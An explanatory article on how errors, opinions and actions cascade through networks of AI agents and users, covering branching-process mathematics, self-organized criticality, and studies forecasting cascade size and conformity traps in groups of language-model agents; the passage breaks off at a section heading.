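# Criticality and cascades in networks of AI agents and human users

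## What cascades and critical points are, and how agents and users form one network

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that reads input, decides what to do and acts with some independence. It might answer a firm's letters, write and run software, or buy and sell on its owner's behalf. A growing share of what agents read comes from other agents. People and agents form one network, because people instruct agents, read what they write, and supply the data developers use to train the next model. A cascade is a chain of changes in which one member of the network changes state and causes others to change. Its size is the total number of members that change.

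Most cascades in most networks are tiny. But some networks can pass a critical point, beyond which a tiny disturbance may spread to a large part of the network. Researchers do not yet know whether networks of AI agents and their users can reach such a point, or what would bring them to it or prevent them from reaching it.

### Agents, users and the links between them

The nodes, or members, of the network are agents and users. A user is any person who instructs an agent, reads its output or supplies data it learns from. Four kinds of link join them, and a single mistake can pass along all four. Suppose an agent at a wholesale firm summarises a customs notice and gets a date wrong by a month. A purchasing agent at another company reads the summary and plans its orders around the wrong date (agent to agent). It then tells its manager when the goods will arrive (agent to user). The manager believes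 it, instructs another agent to rebook the lorries, and gives the purchasing agent a good rating (user to agent). Later the manager mentions the date in a trade forum, a developer collects the forum's text as training data, and the next version of a language model learns the date (user to model, through retraining).

The link from user to model is the slowest of these, but it has the widest reach, because retraining a model affects every agent that runs on it, while a message affects only those who read it.

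Errors, opinions and conventions, such as a format for invoices, can all spread through a network. In a market, one agent's sale lowers a price and sets off other agents' sales. Actions can also spread, as when one agent cancels a booking and three others cancel the bookings that depended on it. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, argue that tests of one model with one user miss these effects, because one model's output becomes the next model's input and small deviations can grow on the way. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

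*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment on a chain, the simplest kind of network. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles, and GPT-3.5 rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers per step. Both models are old, so the rate is no guide to present agents. The chain also leaves out what makes cascades dangerous, because each text had exactly one reader, while a text in a real network may have none or fifty.

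### The branching number

How far a disturbance goes depends above all on the branching number, R: the average number of further nodes that each affected node affects directly. Suppose that six agents read a given agent's output, and that each of them repeats an error in it with probability 0.15. Then R = 6 × 0.15 = 0.9. The first faulty agent produces 0.9 further faulty agents on average, these produce 0.81, those 0.73, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the generations add up to a finite total:

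1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

This is the mean cascade size, counting the node where the cascade started. *Field-theoretic approach to the universality of branching processes* (2018) contains the same expression for the mean size of an "avalanche", as physicists call a cascade. The mean is 2 at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9, and 100 at R = 0.99. In the example, R rises from 0.9 to 0.99 if the chance of repeating an error rises from 0.15 to 0.165. Few tests of a single agent would detect that difference, but it makes the average cascade ten times larger.

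The average also hides a good deal. If the number of nodes that each node affects follows a Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of independent, individually unlikely events), the probability of a cascade of size s is roughly proportional to

s^(−3/2) · R^(s−1) · e^(s(1−R))

a formula that *Theoretical foundations of studying criticality in the brain* (2023) applies to bursts of activity among neurons. The term s^(−3/2) falls slowly as s grows. The other two terms together act as a cut-off: they hardly matter for small cascades, and beyond a certain size they make larger ones very rare. The table gives that size along with the spread around the mean.

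| R | Mean size | Standard deviation | Disturbances that affect no other node | Cut-off size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% | about 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% | about 190 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 1,000 | 37% | about 20,000 |

Even at R = 0.99, more than a third of all disturbances trigger no others. Someone who watched only a few would probably conclude that the network was safe.

At R = 1 the cut-off disappears, leaving s^(−3/2), a power law with exponent 3/2. At every scale, a cascade ten times as large is about 32 times as rare. About 8% of disturbances reach 100 nodes or more, and 0.8% reach 10,000 or more. Every cascade still ends, but the mean size is infinite. Durations also follow a power law, with exponent 2 (reviewed in Marković and Gros, 2013, *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*).

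Above R = 1, some disturbances never die out. A disturbance dies out only if every branch it starts also dies out, so if the number of branches follows a Poisson distribution, the probability q of dying out must satisfy q = e^(−R(1−q)). For R = 1.5, q = 0.42, so about 58% of disturbances go on for ever. In a real network, they go on until they run short of nodes they have not yet reached, which can happen quickly. At R = 2, twenty generations are enough to reach a million nodes. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, Gu and colleagues let one manipulated image spread through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps it needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size, which is the pattern that steady multiplication produces.

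R determines where the threshold lies, but above it, a disturbance's chance of surviving also depends on how unevenly influence is spread across nodes. When R = 1.5 and each node affects either two others or none, 67% of disturbances survive. If the number of others each node affects instead follows a geometric distribution, which varies more widely than a Poisson distribution with the same mean, only 33% survive. Anyone who reports R for a real network should therefore also report how unevenly influence is spread.

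The arithmetic assumes that each affected node reaches nodes not yet affected, acts independently of the others and has the same R, and that the network is very large. Real networks break these assumptions. According to *Self-organized criticality as a fundamental property of neural systems*, the critical point in a finite system widens into a small range of values with most of the same properties. For 2,000 agents, that range extends at least down to R = 0.97, where the cut-off in cascade size is about 2,200. This is more than the whole network, so an observer could hardly tell R = 0.97 from R = 1.

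### Three things that all go by the name "critical"

*25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015) found several meanings of "critical" in the field's founding papers alone. It recommends the word "threshold" for the level at which a single element gives way. In networks of agents, it helps to distinguish three larger phenomena, because they do different kinds of harm and a test for one can miss another.

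The critical point is R = 1, where each disturbance triggers one more on average. The share of disturbances that never die out rises continuously from zero at that point. If the number each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the share is about 2% at R = 1.01 and about 18% at R = 1.1. The susceptibility, the factor by which the system magnifies a small push, is 1/(1 − R) in this model and grows without limit as R approaches 1 from below. Accidents at the critical point have no typical size, so an operator may log a thousand minor incidents and still have no sound estimate of the worst one to come. But mean cascade size rises before R reaches 1, so an operator who measures it has some warning.

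An abrupt jump between stable states works differently, and the value at which it happens is called a tipping point. Suppose that each of 1,000 purchasing agents uses whichever of two invoice formats most of its contacts use. One agent that changes format converts nobody and soon changes back, so R is zero and the cascade statistics look healthy. Then a software update switches 700 agents overnight, and most of the others follow. From that day, an agent that returns to the old format converts nobody either. Physicists call such a change first-order. According to *Radical embodied cognitive neuroscience*, it differs from a continuous transition in that two phases can exist side by side at the transition. A jump can also follow from a change in the agents themselves. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Leonardos and Piliouras on learning agents, where changing how much the agents experimented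 altered the number and stability of the states in which a game could settle. The harm from an abrupt jump is that a whole population moves to a worse belief or practice and stays there after the cause has gone.

In self-organized criticality, a system's own dynamics carry it to a critical point without anyone tuning it. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987) introduced the idea in *Self-Organized Criticality* with a model now called the sandpile. In the usual description, grains of sand fall one at a time on random squares of a grid. When a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours, which may bring a neighbour up to four and make it topple too. Grains leave the grid only by falling off the edge. The next grain falls after all the toppling has stopped.

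On a nearly empty grid, most grains stay where they land, and the pile grows. On an overfull grid, avalanches run to the edge and carry sand away. The pile settles between these two states, where avalanches can only just cross the grid and come in all sizes. Bak and colleagues began with overloaded grids, let them come to rest, disturbed single squares and counted how many others each disturbance reached. On a 50-by-50 grid, the distribution of sizes, averaged over 200 samples, followed a power law over about a hundredfold range.

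Their exponent was about 1, well below 3/2. On a flat grid, neighbouring branches keep running into each other, which breaks the assumption of fresh nodes. According to *Scale Invariant Avalanches* (2011), 3/2 holds for branching on a lattice only above four dimensions. *Self-Organized Branching Processes* connects the sandpile to R. In that model, each active node sets off two others or none, and the chance of setting off two adjusts itself as the system runs until it settles at one half. R is then exactly 1, and the exponent is again 3/2.

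Two features of the sandpile model suggest that making agents safer one at a time may not make a network safe. Watkins and colleagues quote later mathematical work showing that the average square in the settled pile holds 2.125 grains, though it could hold three without toppling. Finding a comfortable margin in every agent would therefore not rule out self-organized criticality. Raising the threshold for toppling does not help either, because, as Bak and colleagues point out, it only shifts all the heights by the same amount. The pile grows until it has used up the extra margin, and then the avalanches return.

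Networks of agents might behave like the sandpile, which does not need a grid. *Optimization by Self-Organized Criticality* describes a version that works on any network, where a node topples when it holds more grains than it has neighbours. Unfinished tasks that overloaded agents pass to their contacts would be a fairly close match for the grains. Trust would be a looser match if owners relax their checks while nothing goes wrong and tighten them after a bad failure, since that would raise R in quiet times and lower it in bad ones. Both matches are conjectures. Watkins and colleagues list three conditions that they expect to produce self-organized criticality: elements with thresholds or some other non-linear response, activity in bursts, and disturbances so infrequent that each burst ends before the next one arrives. Real sand does not always meet these conditions, and a busy network of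 agents may well fail the third, because new disturbances arrive all the time.

### Why a large cascade does not prove criticality

A network well below the critical point still occasionally produces a large cascade. At R = 0.9, if the number of nodes each node triggers follows a Poisson distribution, about one disturbance in sixty reaches 100 nodes or more. Networks far above the critical point produce large cascades routinely. A single large cascade is therefore consistent with a network on either side of the critical point, and also with a tipping point.

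It is also compatible with no spreading at all. If a thousand agents run on the same model and a certain invoice makes that model fail, all thousand fail on the day the invoice arrives. R is zero, but the failures look like an enormous cascade in the log. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes, shows how hard it is to separate contagion from a shared reaction. Hammond and colleagues present it as a feedback loop in which each trading program's sales affect what the others do next. They add that programs with similar strategies can create instability by reacting to the same signal at the same moment. The two problems need different remedies, because cutting links stops contagion but doesn't fix a shared flaw.

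A collection of cascades that seems to follow a power law is better evidence, but not proof. Marković and Gros review models that produce very large events without a critical point, including systems optimised to withstand the usual shocks but vulnerable to unusual ones. Other distributions can look like a power law over a limited range, so the claim that cascades follow one needs a proper statistical test.

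A network without a critical point can still cause harm. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes both sudden catastrophes, such as a blackout in an AI-controlled power grid, and slow erosion, such as growing polarisation on social media. Such erosion can continue for years even if every cascade is small.

### How the question came to AI agents, and how to assess a network

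Physicists worked out most of this theory for sand, magnets and neurons. Hammond and colleagues brought it to AI agents in 2025, when they listed network effects and destabilising dynamics among seven risk factors for systems of many agents. They expected networks to become larger, faster and denser as AI nodes replaced human ones, and warned that small changes in the parts might then abruptly change the whole system. They also noted that research on such dynamics had mostly dealt with small abstract games and simple learning programs.

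Funding followed in June 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million from the company and four partners. The stated reason was that large groups of agents can suddenly develop new collective behaviour, and nobody yet has the tools to predict, measure or monitor such transitions. One of the four priority areas is the science of agent networks, including how they fail or become volatile. The call, Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, offers grants of up to $1 million for projects of one to two years, so most results are still to come.

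Somebody who has to judge a particular network now can nevertheless get a long way with existing methods, taken in this order:

1. Measure how one agent responds, that is, the probability that it adopts a state given what its contacts have done.
2. Calculate the threshold from that response. For small disturbances this means R, or the cascade condition of the network scientist Duncan Watts. For a settled population it means the smallest committed group that can overturn it.
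3. Correct for the shape of the network, since a few nodes with very many contacts can move the threshold.
4. Add the users, who may pass a disturbance on or stop it.
5. Add retraining, through which today's output becomes part of tomorrow's model.
6. Check whether agents act alike because they share a model or a signal, without influencing one another.
7. Test the recorded cascades against what a critical network would produce and against the alternatives.

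## Predicting a cascade from how a single agent responds

An operator can ask an agent the same question hundreds of times, wiping its memory after each answer and changing one detail at a time, which is impossible with a person. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) used this to forecast cascades. They measured how one agent responds to its contacts, put the result into an equation, and compared the forecast with simulations in which a language model made every decision. Their agents share posts on a social network. The posts can stand in for other things that agents pass on, including errors, although an agent may well respond differently to an error.

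### Measuring one agent

Baumann and Starnini prompted mistral:7b, a small model that anyone can download and run, to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. They showed the agent a post, told it that m of the k peers it follows support the post (k is the agent's degree), and asked whether it would reshare the post, YES or NO. They estimated the response function f(m, k), the probability of a YES, from 200 independent queries for each combination of m and k, with a standard error of at most 0.035. If the model declined to take a position five times in a row, they picked the answer at random. They tested four political posts and covered nearly every degree from 1 to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

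The agents almost never share a post when only a small fraction of their contacts have, and almost always share it when all of them have. In between, the probability of sharing also depends on how many contacts the agent has. An agent that sees 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shares it with a probability of at most 0.01. If it sees 20 of its 100 contacts share, the probability is between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Baumann and Starnini define the threshold fraction as the fraction of contacts that must have shared for an agent to be as likely as not to share. It is 0.28 to 0.34 for agents with 20 contacts, 0.18 to 0.29 for those with 50, and 0.08 to 0.12 for those with 152.

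Classic models assume that people wait until a fixed fraction or a fixed number of their contacts have acted. These agents fit neither assumption, because they need about six or seven sharers when they have 20 contacts and between 12 and 18 when they have 152. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) had already found in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* that group size changes how strongly agents follow a majority. Baumann and Starnini call the evidence on people mixed. Skype users' thresholds, measured as fractions, appear not to depend on how many contacts they have, while well-connected Twitter users are less likely to pass on any given message.

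### From one agent's answers to a cascade

In the simulations an agent gets more than one chance to share. Each time another contact shares, the agent receives the prompt again with the new count, and once it has shared it can't go back. So f(m, k) is not yet the probability that an agent with m sharing contacts has shared. That probability is one minus the chance that it refused every time:

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] · [1 − f(2, k)] · … · [1 − f(m, k)]

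An agent with three contacts might share with probability 0.23 after one of them shares and, if it hasn't already, with probability 0.6 after a second does. The probability that it has shared by then is 1 − 0.77 × 0.4 = 0.69. Repeated exposure therefore makes agents more likely to share than their response to any single exposure suggests.

Gleeson and Cahalane (2007), in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks*, worked out how to get from F to the size of a cascade. The unknown in their equation is q, the probability that a given contact of an agent has shared, if the agent itself has not:

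q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) · Σₖ (k·pₖ/z) · A(k, q)

- ρ₀ is the seed, the fraction of agents that share the post at the start.
- pₖ is the fraction of agents with k contacts, and z is the average number of contacts.
- k·pₖ/z is the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent with k contacts. An agent with ten contacts sits at the end of ten links, so a cascade is ten times as likely to arrive there as at an agent with one.
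- A(k, q) is the probability that this agent shares. It is the average of F(m, k) over the number m of its other k − 1 contacts that have shared, when each has done so with probability q. That number follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k − 1 tosses of a biased coin.

The University of Vermont's *Complex Networks, CSYS/MATH 303* (2010) reprints part of the derivation, which treats the network as a tree. Each agent decides after all the agents below it have decided and before the one above it has shared, so A counts only k − 1 contacts. The tutorial *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) describes a simpler equation that ignores this order. For a network in which everyone has four contacts and adopts once two of them have, with a seed of 5.5%, the simpler equation predicts that everyone adopts. In simulations with 100,000 nodes, only a very small fraction adopted.

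To solve the equation, put q = 0 into the right-hand side, take the value that comes out, put that in, and repeat until q stops changing. The cascade stops at the first value where q settles, even if a larger solution exists. The final fraction of agents that share is then

ρ = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) · Σₖ pₖ · H(k, q)

where H is the same average as A, but over all k contacts.

Suppose that every agent has ten contacts and shares once three of them have. If 5% of agents share at the start, q settles at 0.07 and 7.6% of agents end up sharing. If 5.3% share at the start, q rises slowly to 1 and every agent shares. The tipping seed, the smallest seed from which the cascade reaches at least half of the agents, is about 5.2% here.

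### How well the forecasts matched

Baumann and Starnini simulated three kinds of network with 1,000 agents each. Two were random graphs, in which every pair of agents is equally likely to be linked. Agents had an average of two contacts in one and five in the other. In the third, a Barabási–Albert network, agents join one at a time and link to three existing agents, preferring those that already have many links. Agents in this network have close to six contacts on average, but a few hubs have more than a hundred. For each post and network, they ran 100 cascades at each of 12 seed sizes (nine in one case). The table shows two measured responses for each post and the tipping seeds that the equation predicts.

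| Post | f(1, 2) | f(1, 3) | Random, 2 contacts | Random, 5 contacts | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 0.41 | 0.20 | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 0.04 | 0.02 | above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 0.69 | 0.23 | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

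On the two denser networks, every post behaves as in the example with ten contacts. The cascade stays small until the seed reaches several per cent of the agents, then jumps to most of the network. On the sparse network, only the gun post's cascade jumps. The other cascades grow smoothly with the seed, so their tipping seed is just the point where the curve passes one half.

In the full simulations, the lowest and highest tipping seeds were 5.9% and 20.6% on the denser random network, against forecasts of 5.8% and 21.1%. On the network with hubs, they were 5.6% and 14.7%, against forecasts of 4.4% and 13.3%. The gun post on the sparse network needed a seed of about 3%, nearly twice the forecast. Baumann and Starnini attribute such gaps near the tipping point to the small size of the networks, which makes the jump less sharp. The police post is harder to explain because it spread slightly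 earlier than predicted from its measured response, and on both random networks the simulations were closer to a cruder forecast that ignores degree.

The overall agreement is less surprising than it looks, as Baumann and Starnini point out. Their agents know only the post, m and k, and the measurement covered exactly those three. A match shows that the equation suits these networks and that the measurement left out nothing that mattered, but it doesn't show that agents with more information would be as easy to predict.

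### When a single sharer is enough

Most accidents start with one faulty agent rather than with 5% of all agents. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, derived the condition under which a single node can start a cascade that covers a sizeable part of even an infinitely large network. In his model, each node adopts a new state once at least a certain fraction of its contacts have.

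On a sparse random network, hardly any agent has two sharing contacts early in a cascade. The cascade can therefore grow only through agents for which one is enough. Follow a link from an agent that has just shared. With probability k·pₖ/z it leads to an agent with k contacts, which shares with probability f(1, k). That agent then has k − 1 contacts that may not have seen the post yet. Multiplying these terms and adding up over all degrees gives the average number of agents that each new sharer sets off:

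R = Σₖ (k·pₖ/z) · (k − 1) · f(1, k)

A tiny seed can set off a global cascade if R, the branching number for networks with mutual links, is above 1. In these networks, each agent that receives the post gets it from one of its own contacts. *Dynamical Systems on Networks* derives the same condition from the equation for q. When the seed is vanishingly small, q = 0 is always a solution, and the sum above is G′(0), the slope of the equation's right-hand side at that point. If this slope is above 1, even the smallest disturbance pushes q away from zero.

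When every agent has three contacts, the sum has a single term. For the gun post, R = 2 × 0.82 = 1.64, and a lone sharer sets off a large cascade about 99% of the time. For the police post, R = 2 × 0.23 = 0.46, and a lone sharer triggers 1.3 further shares on average before the post stops spreading.

Agents in real networks differ in how many contacts they have, and this can reverse the prediction of whether a post will cascade. On the sparse random network, Baumann and Starnini found R = 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. Of that 0.79, agents with two contacts contribute about 0.27 and agents with three about 0.44, leaving about 0.08 for all the rest. The probability that an agent with four contacts shares the post after only one of them has shared it is therefore at most about 0.15, compared with 0.82 for an agent with three. If every agent had four contacts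 instead of three, R would fall from 1.64 to 0.45 or less.

More links can thus protect a network against small disturbances, because each contact has less influence. Watts found the same effect in a model where an agent switched once at least 18% of its contacts had switched. A single agent could set off global cascades only if the average number of contacts was roughly between one and six. At the lower limit, where the network is barely connected, cascade sizes followed the power law with exponent 3/2.

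Cascades are harder to foresee near the upper limit. Most agents there have too many contacts for any one to sway them, so nearly every disturbance stops immediately. But a small connected group of agents that one contact can sway still extends across the network, and a disturbance that reaches this group eventually spreads to almost everyone. Near this limit, Watts disturbed a network of 1,000 nodes 1,000 times and saw only one global cascade.

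An R below 1 also doesn't rule out a cascade when many agents start sharing at once. The gun post on the sparse network has R = 0.79, but according to the equation the network tips if 16 of the 1,000 agents share the post at the same time. In the example with ten contacts, R is zero because no agent reacts to a single sharer, yet the network still tips at a seed of 5.2%. Assessing a network therefore requires both R, for isolated faults, and the tipping seed, for faults that reach many agents at once, such as a bad software update.

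### Why small errors matter most near the threshold

For a cascade that starts from a seed of any size, the susceptibility is 1/(1 − G′), where G′ is the slope of the right-hand side of the equation at the value where q settles. G′ replaces R.

For a tiny seed, G′ equals R, so the gun post on the sparse network has a susceptibility of 4.8 and the other posts have at most 1.5. With a larger seed, G′ and R differ. In the example with ten contacts and a seed of 5%, R is still zero, but G′ is 0.75 and the susceptibility is 4. At the tipping seed, G′ reaches 1 and the susceptibility becomes infinite.

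The same factor magnifies measurement errors. When every agent has three contacts, the threshold is f(1, 3) = 0.5. An operator who overestimates f(1, 3) by 0.02 will forecast 1.5 further shares from a lone post instead of 1.3 if the true value is 0.23, but about 74 instead of about 24 if it is 0.47. Near the threshold, 200 queries give a standard error of 0.035, which is too large to tell which side the network is on. Reducing it to 0.005 takes 10,000 queries.

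Baumann and Starnini show that, for small errors, the error in the predicted final cascade size is a weighted sum of the errors in the measured response. The weights are largest for values of m near k × q, the number of sharing contacts an agent typically has once the cascade settles, so extra queries are most useful there. A good approach is to measure the response roughly, solve for q, and then use the remaining queries around m = k × q.

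### What goes wrong with a single curve

Measuring one curve and using it for every agent takes fewer measurements than measuring f at every degree. Baumann and Starnini tested several ways of doing this on their 12 combinations of post and network. The errors below are absolute differences from the forecast that uses the full response, as a fraction of all agents, averaged over seed sizes from 0.5% to 30%.

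| Response given to every agent | Mean error | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in which each degree counts once | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Average weighted by how many agents have each degree | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Average weighted by how often a link leads to each degree | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Response with 155 contacts, read as a fraction | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Response with 155 contacts, read as a count | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.70 |

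The plain average usually predicts too much spreading. On the network with hubs, 71% of agents have three to five contacts, but the 11% with ten or more account for 94% of the weight in the average because their degrees take so many different values. The averaged agent therefore behaves almost like a hub, sharing when a much smaller fraction of its contacts have shared than a typical agent needs. For the post about limiting migration, it reaches a 50% chance of sharing when 20% of its contacts have shared, while most real agents in the network need 37% to 46%. The plain average forecasts a tipping seed of 1% or less, compared with 4% to 13% using the full response.

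For the gun post on the sparse network, the error has the opposite sign. The average response to one sharer among three contacts is 0.45, but the measured value is 0.82. The forecast misses the jump and is too low by up to half of the population. A false alarm costs money, but this error would lead an operator to approve a network in which a seed of a few per cent can set off a cascade.

A response measured in one large group, as in the usual experiment where every agent sees all the others, gives even worse predictions. If we assume that an agent on a network reacts to the same fraction of sharers as it did in the large group, we predict that every post spreads everywhere from the smallest seed, because one contact out of three is already a large fraction. If we assume that it reacts to the same number of sharers, we predict that almost nothing spreads, because an agent with three contacts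 never sees a dozen sharers.

No correction factor can repair such a forecast afterwards, because posts whose responses depend on degree to almost the same extent can have very different errors. On the denser random network, three such posts had errors of 0.037, 0.073 and 0.113. The error depends on the values of m and k at which the average is wrong, and on whether the cascade passes through them. Averaging causes no error if every agent has the same number of contacts. When Baumann and Starnini kept the average at seven contacts but gradually made the number of contacts more unequal across agents, the error of the plain average rose from zero to between 0.17 and 0.30.

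Leaving out degrees that no agent has is a safer way to save queries. If no agent has more than 20 contacts, there are 210 combinations of m and k, and 200 queries for each come to 42,000. Watts' condition requires only f(1, k), which takes 4,000 queries.

### How far the method reaches

All these numbers come from one small model, one prompt and four posts, and Baumann and Starnini did not test whether the unusual response to the gun post persists when the wording changes. Other models may respond quite differently. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had seven models classify texts and then showed each one another model's dissenting answer, with an explanation. They scored the shift towards the other answer from 0 to 1. Among the largest models of each family, the average shift ranged from 0.28 for gpt-oss-20b to 0.89 for gemma-3-27b,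 both on detecting sarcasm.

Neither a model's size nor its confidence reliably predicted how easily it was swayed. When the gemma model worked alone, it gave the same answer every time for 99.95% of the sarcasm texts, yet it was the easiest to sway. Which model was listening mattered more than which was speaking, so one response function per model may be a fair approximation in a mixed network. But some pairs of models departed from this pattern, and in 7% to 15% of cases, depending on the task, the listener moved further away from the other model's answer.

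The formula for F fails if agents remember their refusals, because it treats each refusal as independent of the last. In the earlier example, an agent that sticks to its first refusal stays at 0.23, no matter how many times the formula assumes it reconsiders, while one that becomes less likely to refuse each time may end up above 0.69. *Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion* (Dodds and Watts, 2004) gives a model in which each individual adds up its exposures over a recent period, so theory exists for some of these cases. The operator would have to measure how an agent responds to a whole history, which takes many more queries.

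Agents usually also read what their contacts write, not just how many of them agree. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Physics of Agents*, using about 10,000 groups, typically of 32 agents with different personas or expertise, that exchanged written messages over eight rounds. Given only the starting opinions, a fairly simple model could still predict how opinions changed, even on kinds of network not used to fit it. However, the researchers fitted the model to records of agents already interacting, so the result suggests that such agents can be predictable, but not that testing a single agent is enough to predict them.

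The equation for q also assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely in contact with each other, which is untrue of most teams and friendship groups. *The unreasonable effectiveness of tree-based theory for networks with clustering* (2010) compared such equations with simulations of Watts' model on real networks. The equations accurately predicted where cascade size jumps for Facebook and the Internet, but not for the other networks. Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson (2010), in *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks*, derived a cascade condition for one class of networks with many triangles of mutual contacts, and found that more triangles can make cascades larger or smaller.

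The simulated networks contained no people, who might check a post before sharing it or spread it faster than any agent. The agents also could not withdraw a post once they had shared it. This assumption suits messages, which are hard to take back, but agents can abandon a convention or change their minds. Predicting a cascade in those cases requires a different calculation, one that lets agents switch in both directions.

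## Finding how many agents it takes to flip a settled population

When agents can switch back, as with the two invoice formats, a single defector cannot move a settled population. Overturning the settled state takes a critical mass, which is the smallest share of agents who never change their position that is enough to convert the others. An operator needs to know how large that share is, and whether the others switch back once the committed agents have gone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed that an operator can largely answer both questions using two numbers measured on one agent.

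### Measuring conformity and bias

De Marzo and colleagues gave an agent a list of all the other agents in its group, each with a random name and one of two opinions, and told it to reply only with the opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and did not know its previous opinion. They tested nine models, mainly in groups of 50 agents, on 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, such as "globalism" or "nationalism", and a few were trivial, such as "cats" or "dogs".

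They describe the state of a group by m, the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. At an even split m is 0, and when 75% support the first opinion it is 0.5. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent picks the first opinion followed the same S-shaped curve:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity. At β = 0 the agent answers at random, and above β = 1 it exaggerates small majorities. For example, with β = 2 and no bias, an agent that sees 55% of the others on one side joins them 60% of the time. The other number, h, measures bias, and if it is positive, the agent leans towards the first opinion even when the others are evenly split. Since h describes an agent that can see the others' opinions, testing the agent alone may give a different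 value.

Two measurements are enough for a first estimate of β and h, because artanh(2P − 1) = βm + βh is a straight line in m (artanh is the inverse of tanh). Suppose an agent picks the first opinion in 60% of queries when the others are evenly split (m = 0), and in 17% when only a quarter of them support it (m = −0.5). The values of artanh(2P − 1) are then 0.20 and −0.79. The slope is 0.99/0.5, so β is about 2 and h is about 0.20/2 = 0.1. An operator also needs measurements between these two points to check whether the curve fits.

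### When a group stays stuck against its own bias

In a large group, m settles at a value that the agents' own choices reproduce. An agent that picks the first opinion with probability P contributes 2P − 1 to m on average, so the condition is

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

For β = 2 and h = 0.1, this equation has three solutions. At m = 0.97, almost 99% of the agents hold the opinion they lean towards. At m = −0.93, about 97% hold the other one, and they stay there because each agent sees a majority large enough to outweigh its bias. The third solution, m = −0.20, is unstable and separates the other two. A large group that starts with more than 40% of its agents on the favoured side settles at m = 0.97, and one that starts with fewer gets stuck at m = −0.93. De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck state "misaligned", by which they mean that it goes against the group's own leaning, not against human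 values.

The boundary of this trap follows from the slopes of the two sides. The left-hand side is a line with slope 1. The right-hand side is an S-curve with slope β(1 − m²) wherever it crosses the line, and its steepest slope is β. If β is 1 or less, the curve can cross the line only once, and no trap exists. If β is above 1, a small bias leaves three crossings. A growing bias shifts the curve sideways until the stuck state and the unstable one merge, at which point the curve only touches the line. There the slopes are equal, β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = −s with s = √(1 − 1/β). Putting this value back into the condition gives the largest bias that still permits a trap:

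h_c = s − artanh(s)/β

For β = 2, s is 0.71, artanh(s) is 0.88, and h_c is 0.71 − 0.44 = 0.27.

| β | h_c | Probability of picking the favoured opinion at an even split, if h = h_c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | no trap | – |
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |

The last row is worrying because it shows that a group of agents can hold the wrong answer almost unanimously even if each agent looks reliable. These agents pick the right answer more than nine times out of ten when their peers are divided.

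More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had lower β and fewer pairs inside the boundary. To test the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs per model and, for each pair, started ten groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. Groups with pairs inside the boundary tended to stay on that side, and the others returned to the favoured one.

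The starting split can affect which opinion a group settles on. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents that began evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on self-identification. When 70% of agents began with biological sex classification, some groups settled on each side, and when 90% did, virtually all groups stayed with it. Gemma groups always returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", and Llama 3.1 8B groups did not get trapped by a starting majority on the gender pair.

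De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve, because larger models in each of three families followed the majority more closely. Their data only partly support this. The difference was pronounced in just one family, Qwen2.5, and the larger models in the other two also had slightly stronger biases, which makes a trap less likely.

The trap isn't permanent in a small group, because chance will eventually make enough agents switch at once. The expected wait grows very steeply with group size. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the equations of the magnet model that De Marzo and colleagues borrow imply that every 50 additional agents multiply the wait by roughly 2,600. A team of ten might switch back within a day, but in practice a population of 500 never would.

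### How many stubborn agents it takes

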